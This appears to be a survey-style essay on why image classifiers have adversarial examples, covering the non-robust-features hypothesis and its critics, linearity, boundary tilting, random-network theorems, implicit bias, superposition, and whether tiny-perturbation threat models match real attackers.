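In the geometric view, an adversarial example is an error that happens to lie close to a correctly classified image. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, instead attributed adversarial examples to patterns in photographs that predict the correct label but are too faint for people to notice. A network trained only for accuracy will use anything that predicts the label, including these patterns, and an attacker can reverse them with a tiny perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues accept that geometry may set some limits, but argue that it cannot be the full explanation, because people have trained reasonably robust networks on ordinary photographs.

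### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the data. One feature might measure how furry an image is. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the data and ρ is greater than 0. A useful feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is γ-robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst permitted perturbation of each image:

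E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with the minimum over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above 0 but not the second for any γ ≥ 0, so under attack it points to the wrong class on average.

Suppose every CIFAR-10 picture of a dog contains a fixed pattern that raises some pixel values by 0.01 and lowers the rest by 0.01, and every cat picture contains the reverse pattern. Everything else varies independently from pixel to pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.2, twenty times the strength of the pattern. Adding the values that the dog pattern raises and subtracting those it lowers gives a total, over all 3,072 values, of about +31 for an average dog and −31 for an average cat, with a standard deviation of 11. The sign of this total identifies the animal 99.7% of the time. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 can move the total by 96, taking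 the average dog from +31 to −65. In the notation above, the feature's usefulness is 0.94, and under attack it falls to −2.0.

Ordinary training does not distinguish between a pattern people do not see and a visible one, such as a tail or ears. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that ordinary training learns mainly the non-robust features in a simplified kind of data, where those features are dense and the robust ones are sparse. It also proves that adversarial training strengthens the robust features in such data.

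Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. Suppose the two classes are centred at +1 and −1 in one direction, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and at +0.1 and −0.1 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Either direction alone gives 97.7% accuracy. The most accurate classifier uses both and reaches 99.8%, but it gives the second direction ten times as much weight as the first, so a typical point is only 0.2 from the decision boundary. The distance is 1.0 for a classifier that uses the first direction alone. Ilyas and colleagues proved that robust training acts as if the data varied more in every direction than they do, which mostly reduces the weight on directions with little variation.

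Two other papers support this view. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) reports low-magnitude directions in data that help ordinary classifiers but that robust classifiers cannot use. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) used artificial data with known features and found that adversarial training made networks drop exactly the non-robust features.

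### Two experiments with altered training images

Nobody has a list of the features in real photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks as filters. Their first experiment tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10:

1. Train a network adversarially, so that it relies mainly on robust features.
2. For each training image x, pick another training image at random. Adjust its pixels by gradient descent until the network's last internal layer has nearly the same values for it as for x.
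3. Give the adjusted image the label of x.
4. Train a new network on the adjusted images in the ordinary way, and test it on normal images.

The randomly chosen image is unrelated to the label, so only features that the first network uses should still predict the label. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. The table gives accuracy on the normal test set, with attacks under two ℓ2 limits.

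| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on normal images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, on normal images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on images filtered by a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on images filtered by an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Changing only the training images therefore gave an ordinarily trained network some robustness, though much less than adversarial training did. More surprisingly, a network trained on the control images still classified 87.7% of normal test images correctly. The control images mostly looked like the randomly chosen pictures they were made from, so their labels would have seemed wrong to a person.

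The second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough on their own:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. For each training image, choose a target label, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one on the list. Under the rule, "dog" becomes "frog".
3. Use PGD, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, to make the network give the target label.
4. Label the altered image with the target, and train a new network on these images alone.
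5. Test the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, the new network scored 63.3% with random targets and 43.7% with the fixed rule. On a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes, it scored 87.9% and 64.4%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

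The fixed rule is the stricter test, because a network that learned the visible objects would label every dog a frog and score close to zero. The new network gave the next class on the list for only 16.2% of test images. When Ilyas and colleagues instead made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, the new network gave the next class for 65.5% of test images and was correct on 5.8%. The useful information in the original experiment must therefore have come from the perturbations made against the ordinary network.

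This is strong evidence that some adversarial perturbations contain patterns that also occur in normal photographs. Such patterns could also explain transfer. Two networks trained on different pictures of the same classes can learn the same faint patterns, and a perturbation that reverses them will fool both. Szegedy and colleagues' networks, trained on separate halves of MNIST, fit this explanation. To test it, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images, which they had made with a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

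### Objections and replies

The online journal *Distill* published comments from several researchers, and the original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). In one comment, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer supported the basic idea by showing that networks can classify images from their high-frequency components alone, which look meaningless to people.

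Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, argued that the perturbations also contain traces of robust features. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by 0.1. Random labels remove its correlation with the label, but shifting it by 0.1 towards each image's assigned label creates a weak correlation that a new network could learn. Goh attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy to such leakage in the random-target version. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the fixed-rule version rules this out, because robust features there still strongly indicate the original class and a change of 0.1 cannot reverse them.

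Eric Wallace objected that the second network was only recovering what the first had learned from correct labels. Engstrom and colleagues largely agreed but said this supports their claim, because the second network would have learned nothing useful on normal images if the perturbations had not changed features that predict the label.

Critics have also objected that the definition of a useful, non-robust feature is too loose. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that it can include a robust feature combined with a useless, fragile one. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called the definition vacuous, because every dataset has non-robust features by that definition. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that it is too loose, but said that their experiments rule out Goh's case. In that case, an attack would reverse only the useless part,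 and the new network would then link the robust part to the wrong label and do badly on normal images.

Nakkiran also built adversarial examples that contain no useful features. At each step, the attack moves the image towards the target label for one network and towards the true label for ten others. The table compares this attack with PGD on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The training experiment uses the fixed rule.

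| | PGD | Nakkiran's method |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on the altered images: correct label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Network trained on the altered images: next class | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Almost any image can therefore have an adversarial example that exploits a quirk of one network. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that some do and that fixing such quirks would not remove those. They also took Nakkiran's result as further evidence about transfer, since a new network trained on perturbations that did not transfer learned nothing useful.

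The PGD column weakens a different part of their reply. Engstrom and colleagues had stressed that their fixed-rule network learned the faint patterns more than the visible objects, by 43.7% to 16.2%. In Nakkiran's ℓ∞ test, the network learned the visible objects more, by 40.4% to 23.7%. The perturbations contained useful information in both cases, but which kind of feature a network learns more depends on the details of the attack.

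Nakkiran then showed that networks can become vulnerable even when the data contain no faint patterns to exploit. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. With black as −1 and white as +1, a linear classifier withstands any ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.9. A deep network trained until it fitted 99.9% of its training labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the cause was overfitting to the wrong labels.

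### Do the patterns help other kinds of training?

All these experiments used supervised learning, which trains a network on labelled examples. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* whether the faint patterns also help methods that learn without labels. They made robust and non-robust training sets with Ilyas and colleagues' filtering procedure, then trained networks to match altered copies of the same picture, fill in hidden patches or remove added noise. Finally, they trained a simple linear classifier on each network's internal values.

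Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy of the same method trained on normal images, then took the lowest result across the methods, including supervised learning. On CIFAR-10, the lowest result was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. Adversarial examples transferred well between network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method, not real features.

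The first result does not justify that conclusion. A faint pattern may predict a label very well but be little help in filling in a hidden patch, so training without labels does little to make a network learn it. The relabelling experiment showed directly that the patterns predict labels in normal photographs. The poor transfer between methods is a better objection to the idea that the data alone determine which patterns a network uses. Engstrom and colleagues had already allowed for this in 2019, suggesting that only certain network designs may be able to learn the relevant features.

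Li and colleagues also found that training on images filtered by a robust network gave little protection against AutoAttack. A supervised network trained this way had a robust accuracy of about 12% with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. They suggested that something in the networks must contribute to the vulnerability, as well as the features in the data.

### Measuring the two kinds of adversarial example

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how often attacks use features of the data and how often they use what the team calls adversarial bugs, weak points specific to one set of weights. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged their outputs. For each successful adversarial example, they measured how much this average differed between the original and altered images, then divided by the typical difference between two normal images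 with the same pair of labels to get a score. A score of 1 means the copies respond as differently as they would to, say, a real dog and a real frog. A score near 0 means the perturbation hardly affects the copies, which indicates a bug.

The table gives the share of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that scored below 0.10. The third column shows sharpness-aware training, which keeps the loss low even when the network's weights change slightly.

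| ℓ∞ limit | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

In the ordinary network, most of the successful attacks at the smallest limit used bugs, and almost none did at 8/255. Bugs still exist at larger limits, since Nakkiran's method finds them easily at 8/255, but PGD tends to change features of the data when the limit is large enough.

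The high percentages for the adversarially trained network need similar caution, because far fewer attacks on it succeeded. At a limit of 8/255, it still classified 61.6% of images correctly, while the ordinary network classified 0.7% correctly. Bugs therefore affected roughly 14% of all images at that limit, compared with roughly 38% for the ordinary network at 3/255.

Sharpness-aware training reduced the number of bugs but did not make the features more robust. The average ℓ∞ perturbation needed to change the features was 0.013, the same as for ordinary training, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051. A defence can therefore improve robust accuracy against small perturbations without making a network rely on different patterns.

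Crawford and colleagues also re-examined the weak robustness of networks trained on filtered images. If bugs were responsible, most successful attacks on such a network should have had low scores, but at 8/255 fewer than 10% did. The network was evidently using non-robust features again, even though the filter was supposed to have removed them. Crawford and colleagues attribute this to robust features being partly made up of non-robust ones, so that a new network can learn the non-robust parts without learning the whole robust feature. This casts doubt on how well Ilyas and colleagues' first experiment separated the two kinds of feature, but it does not affect the relabelling experiment.

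Because the copies share a design, a training method and a data set, this measure would count a weakness common to all networks of that kind as a feature of the data. This is a real possibility, since Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer poorly between training methods.

### Have networks learned the wrong concepts?

When an invisible perturbation changes a network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon", this only partly supports the conclusion that the network never learned what its trainers meant by "panda". The experiments show that ordinary networks rely on patterns that people do not notice, and that these patterns predict labels in normal photographs. But the same networks can also learn visible features, as Nakkiran's 40.4% result shows. Adversarial bugs are even weaker evidence for that conclusion, because each one depends on one network's weights and usually has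 no effect on another network trained in the same way.

The inference also assumes that the visible features are the right ones, which the experiments cannot show. Both kinds of feature fit the training labels, so the labels cannot show which kind is right. The assumption is easy to defend for a network that reads road signs, because signs are meant for human drivers and their meaning does not depend on invisible patterns. It is harder to defend in science, where researchers may use a network to find patterns that people have missed.

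Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, compares this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so observations alone do not explain why people should expect emeralds to be green rather than blue after that date. The philosopher W. V. Quine answered that evolution has shaped people to notice properties worth tracking. Buckner points out that this is a practical reason to trust human perception but does not prove that other properties are useless for prediction.

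Buckner argues that researchers have been too quick to treat non-robust features as either noise or real properties of the world. They could also be artefacts, which are patterns produced by the interaction between an instrument and what it measures. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, gives reliable information about where the light came from, but it is not an object in the scene. A pattern can therefore predict labels well without belonging to the animals in the pictures. People's inability to see a pattern does not prove that it is an artefact either, since some birds have four types of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that most people cannot.

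Buckner suggests looking for the same feature with many different methods, as sociologists do when no single measure is fully reliable. Li and colleagues' comparison is close to this test. The non-robust features did poorly in it, although methods that learn without labels may be a harsh test for faint patterns. Another test is whether a pattern helps people control what they are studying. If scientists could use a pattern found by a network to make a protein fold in a chosen way, that would be strong evidence that the pattern was real.

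Buckner also argues that altered images usually have no true label, because they are artificial. This is more convincing for images generated from nothing than for a photograph of a dog with slightly changed pixels. The photograph's true label is still "dog" because a dog was in front of the camera, so a network that gives a different label is wrong, even if it used a real pattern.

Some non-robust features may also be closer to human concepts than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some respond to small details associated with visible features, while others respond to chance patterns in the data set. A network that relied on the fine texture of fur would be using part of what its trainers meant by "dog", even though an attacker could easily alter that texture. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that ordinary training does not favour the features people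 use. Anyone who wants a network to favour them has to build that preference into the training.

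## The view that they come from how networks are built and trained

People who hold this view think that robust networks are possible but that present methods fail to find them. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the basic argument. A linear classifier cannot keep its output constant around each training image and still give different answers for different images. A network with a large enough hidden layer can approximate any function, including one that does both, but training is not guaranteed to find it. The proposed explanations differ over what prevents training from finding such a function.

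### Linear units and tilted boundaries

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on the nearly linear units in networks, which designers choose because they are easy to train. The most common, the ReLU, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. In a network of such units, tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up much as they do in a linear classifier.

Szegedy's group had suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered throughout the input space, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by changing an image of a digit by increasing amounts, ε, in the direction of the one-step attack. The network's scores changed almost linearly with ε, and it misclassified the image over a wide range of ε. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions, which makes it more likely that another network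 will misclassify them too.

They also made adversarial digits for a deep network and gave them to a linear classifier and to an RBF network, whose units respond only to inputs near a particular point. When the deep network and the linear classifier both got a digit wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The deep network and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. The deep network's mistakes were thus mostly the ones a linear model would make.

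The RBF network also misclassified 55.4% of the digits altered by the one-step attack, but its average confidence in these mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. However, RBF units do not generalise well. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper models of this type, every one that was non-linear enough to resist attack did badly even on its training data. They concluded that ease of training makes models easier to fool, and hoped that better algorithms would make it possible to train models that resist attack.

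Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found this explanation unconvincing. Extra pixels increase a perturbation's effect on a linear classifier's score, but they also increase the original image's score, so the ratio need not change. When they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels square, a linear classifier's error rate stayed at 2.7%, and the perturbations needed to fool it looked no fainter. The linear explanation shows why an aligned perturbation does far more damage than random noise, but not why it is so small compared with the visible difference between two classes.

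They also described a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. The left half of each image was noise, and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half, so an attacker could change its output only by visibly changing the shade of the right half.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) raises a different objection. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of its input space. The paper reports that images and their one-step adversarial examples lie in different regions, and that the attack crosses more regions than a random change does. It concludes that this refutes the linear explanation. That goes too far, because a network can still be almost linear across many regions if its slope changes little from one to the next.

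Tanay and Griffin attribute adversarial examples to a boundary between classes that tilts towards the data. If all the photographs lay on a nearly flat sheet, with cats on the left and dogs on the right, a boundary that cut straight down through the sheet would be far from most of them. A boundary tilted until it almost lay along the sheet could still separate cats from dogs, but it would pass just above or below every photograph.

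Tilting has little effect on accuracy because the data hardly vary perpendicular to the sheet. Tanay and Griffin calculated that if the variance is 1 along the sheet and one millionth perpendicular to it, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of points. If the class averages differ only along the sheet, the same tilt reduces their distance from the boundary by a factor of more than six.

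Some tilting improves accuracy, as when a network uses a faint but predictive pattern. Tanay and Griffin thought the strongest adversarial examples came instead from overfitting. In their black-and-white problem, they replaced 5% of the images with pure noise and measured how far the boundary tilted compared with the boundary of a classifier that picks the class with the nearer average image. With a penalty on large weights, the tilt was about 3 degrees. Without the penalty, the classifier fitted every noise image, the tilt was 87 degrees, and barely visible perturbations fooled it.

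The main difficulty is extending this cure to deep networks. The penalty worked only when the classifier received the pixel values directly. Tanay and Griffin also tried whitening, a standard preprocessing step that rescales the data to vary equally in all directions. The classifier's error rate fell to 1.5%, but a perturbation of about 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it, partly because whitening had magnified numerical rounding errors. Deep networks transform their inputs many times, and Tanay and Griffin did not know whether any penalty could prevent tilting in them. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training prevents it.

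### Networks with random weights

Training starts from random weights, and for many network designs there are proofs that adversarial examples exist at that point. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved this for networks whose layers become much narrower from input to output. For almost any choice of random weights, and for most inputs x with d values, some perturbation of length about

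‖x‖/√d

changes the network's answer, and gradient descent with small enough steps finds it. The bound leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Without them, it comes to 0.5 for a mid-grey CIFAR-10 picture, the same as the customary ℓ2 limit.

Unlike the geometric theorems, this result holds for any distribution of inputs, even when a robust classifier exists. Daniely and Schacham consider such cases the most interesting, because people can do the same tasks without being fooled.

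Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, give a simple explanation of why small perturbations can change such a network's output. If the input is scaled to have length √d, where d is its dimension, the size of the network's score and the length of its gradient are both typically about 1. A step of length about 1 in the right direction should therefore change the score's sign, as long as the gradient stays roughly the same during the step. They proved that the gradient does stay roughly the same for perturbations much shorter than √d, unless the number of units is exponentially large. They see this as theoretical confirmation of the linearity hypothesis.

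Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers. They also found that extremely deep random networks have no adversarial examples, because these networks give almost the same output for every input. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers a wider range of activation functions.

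Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* proves that random networks of this type have adversarial examples too, but gives no method for finding them. In February 2026, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* improved the bound on the size of the perturbation needed to the order of ‖x‖/√N, where x is the input and N is the number of values in it. This is essentially the best possible bound, because fooling a random linear classifier also takes a perturbation of about that length. In random convolutional networks, a single gradient step finds a perturbation of this size with at least 95% probability.

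The 2026 theorem requires layers that do not widen too much and smooth units, which excludes the ReLU. It also requires the number of channels (values at each position) to be at least some constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. The theorem does not give the constant, and a colour photograph has only three channels (red, green and blue), so the theorem may not apply to ordinary photographs.

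A more serious difficulty is that nobody uses networks with random weights. Their answers are arbitrary, and training may remove the properties the proofs depend on. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear. Daniely and Schacham ran a small test on networks trained to tell even from odd MNIST digits. They scaled each image to a length of 28, so that ‖x‖/√d was 1, and found adversarial perturbations a few units long for most of the images. This is consistent with their theorem, but the other explanations also predict small perturbations in trained networks.

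Random weights cannot explain transfer either. Two networks with independent random weights have unrelated gradients, so a perturbation made for one should affect the other no more than random noise does, and any transfer must come from what the networks learn.

### Why training misses robust networks

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that training can converge to a vulnerable network even when a robust one exists. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained on m points of length √d that are nearly at right angles to one another and labelled +1 or −1.

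Their robust network has one unit for each training example. If the examples are exactly at right angles, the unit for example xⱼ, with label yⱼ, can compute

yⱼ · max(0, 2(xⱼ · x)/d − 1).

At xⱼ, the second term in the brackets is 2 − 1 = 1, so the unit outputs the correct label. At every other training example, the term is −1, so the unit outputs zero. Moving the input by √d/4 changes the term by at most 0.5, so the unit for that example stays on and the others stay off. For 1,000 examples with 3,072 values each, the network's classification stays correct under any perturbation up to a length of about 13.9.

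Ordinary training does not lead to this network. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent with extremely small steps, once it fits the training data, moves towards a solution of

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ · f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example,

where θ contains all the network's weights. Strictly, the solution need only satisfy the first-order conditions for a minimum. Training therefore tends towards networks that fit the data with small weights.

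By this measure the robust network is very expensive. Each of its units adds about 1 to ½‖θ‖², for a total of about 1,000. Two units can fit the same examples at a cost of about 1.1, by computing x · w with the single direction

w = (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₘxₘ)/d.

All 1,000 examples share a direction, so a perturbation of length √(d/m), about 1.75, is enough to move any of them to the decision boundary. Fooling the robust network takes a perturbation about eight times as long.

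Vardi and colleagues proved that every network satisfying the conditions has this kind of weakness, however many units it has. An attacker can flip the network's label for every training example by subtracting a perturbation along w, of order √(d/m) in length, from the positive examples and adding it to the negative ones. Because w depends only on the training data, the same perturbation fools every such network trained on those data.

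The theorem covers only attacks on training examples, and it requires fewer examples than input values, or at least few examples exactly at the margin. In experiments, the same perturbation still changed almost all the labels when the data set was much larger. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removed both restrictions for data that form clusters with nearly perpendicular centres. The trained networks label new examples accurately, but perturbations much shorter than √d fool them, even when more units are added. For the same data, a network exists that only perturbations of the order of √d can fool.

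These are the clearest proofs that training can cause the weakness, because they show that robust networks of the same design exist. But they cover only networks with a single hidden layer and artificial data that, unlike photographs, form a modest number of nearly perpendicular clusters. No comparable theorem shows that deep image classifiers fail because of how they are trained.

### Superposition

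Networks may also be vulnerable because they store more features, or concepts, than they have dimensions. Many researchers think that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its internal values. A space with 512 dimensions, for example, can hold at most 512 directions at right angles to each other, so a network that stores more features than that has to let some of them overlap, which is called superposition.

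Suppose a network stores three features, fur, wheels and feathers, in two dimensions, as arrows of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart. The network measures fur by how far its internal state extends along the fur arrow. Since the product of any two different arrows is −0.5, the reading is

fur − 0.5 × wheels − 0.5 × feathers.

The reading is correctly 1 for a picture with a fur value of 1 and no wheels or feathers. Natural pictures tend to contain few features at once, so the errors usually stay small. An attacker who changes each feature by 0.3, lowering fur to 0.7 and raising the other two to 0.3, reduces the reading to 0.7 − 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.4. If the network reports fur whenever the reading is above 0.5, it misses fur that is still clearly present. With three separate dimensions, the reading would have been 0.7 and the attack would have failed.

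Stevinson and colleagues tested this idea on an artificial task in which they could calculate the true class after any perturbation. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the true class was the one with the most. The network had to compress the input into fewer dimensions than there were classes. The perturbations that PGD found closely matched those predicted from the overlaps. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. When there were as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at each perturbation limit produced no adversarial examples.

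Superposition can also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the input features varied independently, networks with different starting weights arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlations between pairs of features raised this to 33%. When correlations across all the features led the networks to nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, another common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. They then used the overlaps to predict how much each attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but that network labelled only 58.7% of clean images correctly. With ten dimensions,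 one for each class, clean accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation was only 0.16.

Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have hundreds of dimensions for ten classes, yet attacks at the usual limits fool them almost every time, so overlap between the classes in the final layer is unlikely to be the main cause. Overlap between the many features in earlier layers could still matter, but testing that requires identifying those features. Networks also do not always use all their dimensions. When Stevinson and colleagues trained networks without a narrow layer and strengthened weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions the networks effectively used fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

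Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Gorton and Lewis go further, stating in their title that adversarial examples "are superposition". According to Stevinson and colleagues, Gorton and Lewis showed that changing the amount of superposition can control how vulnerable a network is. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation, but it does not exclude other causes.

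### Which explanations fit together

Several of these explanations can be true at once. The theorems about random networks rely on near-linearity, and superposition helps explain why a nearly linear network is sensitive to particular directions. Both explanations are compatible with networks using real but faint patterns in the data. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on how its direction overlaps with those of other features.

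Boundary tilting is harder to reconcile with the training results. Tanay and Griffin treat the classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearer average as the least vulnerable to attack. In the example with 1,000 perpendicular points, the two-unit network is that classifier if the classes are equally large. It has no tilt, yet it is much easier to fool than the network with one unit per example.

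These explanations also differ on the effect of penalising large weights. Such a penalty protected Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers, but in Vardi and colleagues' setting the tendency towards small weights produces the vulnerable network. In Stevinson and colleagues' transformers, a stronger penalty made attacks follow the overlaps more closely. A remedy that works for linear classifiers could therefore fail in deep networks or make them more vulnerable.

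The explanations also make different predictions about transfer and about what would remove the weakness.

| Proposed cause | Should attacks transfer? | What a cure would need |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly linear units | Yes, between networks that learn similar weights | Less linear units and a way to train them |
| Tilting through overfitting | Little, if the networks train on different images | A penalty that prevents tilting in deep networks |
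| Random starting weights | No | Training that removes the sensitivity present at the start |
| Training that favours small weights | Yes, because the perturbation depends on the data | A training goal that rewards robustness directly |
| Superposition | Yes, if the data lead to similar arrangements | More dimensions, fewer features or less harmful overlaps |

Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, which counts against random weights or overfitting as the whole explanation. Mądry and colleagues' results suggest that nearly linear units are not the whole explanation either. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept the usual kind of units but was much harder to fool than an ordinary one, so changing the training alone can remove part of the weakness.

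## The view that tiny perturbations are the wrong test

In their paper on threat models, Gilmer and colleagues asked whether an attacker would ever need a perturbation to be tiny. They found no convincing case and concluded that most research on defences had little to do with security. Their view is compatible with any explanation of why adversarial examples exist, including those above, because it concerns what robust accuracy under a small perturbation limit shows about the safety of a working system.

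### The argument and its evidence

The argument has five premises:

1. A defence improves security only if it stops something that attackers would otherwise do.
2. Most attackers can make large, visible changes, and many create the whole input themselves.
3. Attackers choose the cheapest method that works.
4. Methods cheaper than computing a tiny perturbation usually work.
5. Defences against tiny perturbations do not stop these cheaper methods, and may make some of them more effective.

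If all five are true, a defence could raise robust accuracy from 0% to 100% without making any real system safer.

To support the claim that attackers have wide freedom, Gilmer and colleagues sorted attacks by what the attacker has to preserve.

| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| An exact likeness to the original | None found |
| The content of a particular original | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
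| An unsuspicious appearance | Disguising a banned visitor's face while guards watch |
| A payload | Spam that must carry its advertisement, or malware that must still run |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Viewers of a pirated boxing match will accept a cropped picture or a wide border, so an uploader trying to evade copyright detection can change the video visibly. Many attackers would benefit from less noticeable changes, but they can still attack with visible ones. Yet well over fifty papers on defences gave the attacker a randomly chosen input and allowed only small changes to it.

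The standard example in those papers was a stop sign altered to deceive a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow down, so the car has to cope with a missing sign anyway.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do. They found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They also obtained data from a security company whose detector uses deep learning to spot phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts had to check. Most of these pages were unlike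 anything in the training data. A small sample of the rest used tricks that have been known for decades.

*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) instead counts such pages as evidence that attackers are adopting adversarial techniques, but ones based on knowledge of phishing rather than on computer vision research. The disagreement is largely about what to call an adversarial example.

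Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure an attack's effort by counting queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money.

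Real attackers also face more than a single network. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has four layers, and the first ones block attacks that rely on large numbers of attempts. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues likewise note that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models are parts of larger systems.

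This evidence shows that simple methods work, but it is weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. The database contains only reported incidents, and a phishing page made with gradients may look the same as one made by hand. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues write, "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites no confirmed case of this in network intrusion detection, and describes simple changes made without knowledge of the detector as the most practical attack there.

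An attacker can also exploit the same weakness without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best one. So even if attackers do not compute gradients, they may still use small perturbations.

### Do the usual defences make other attacks easier?

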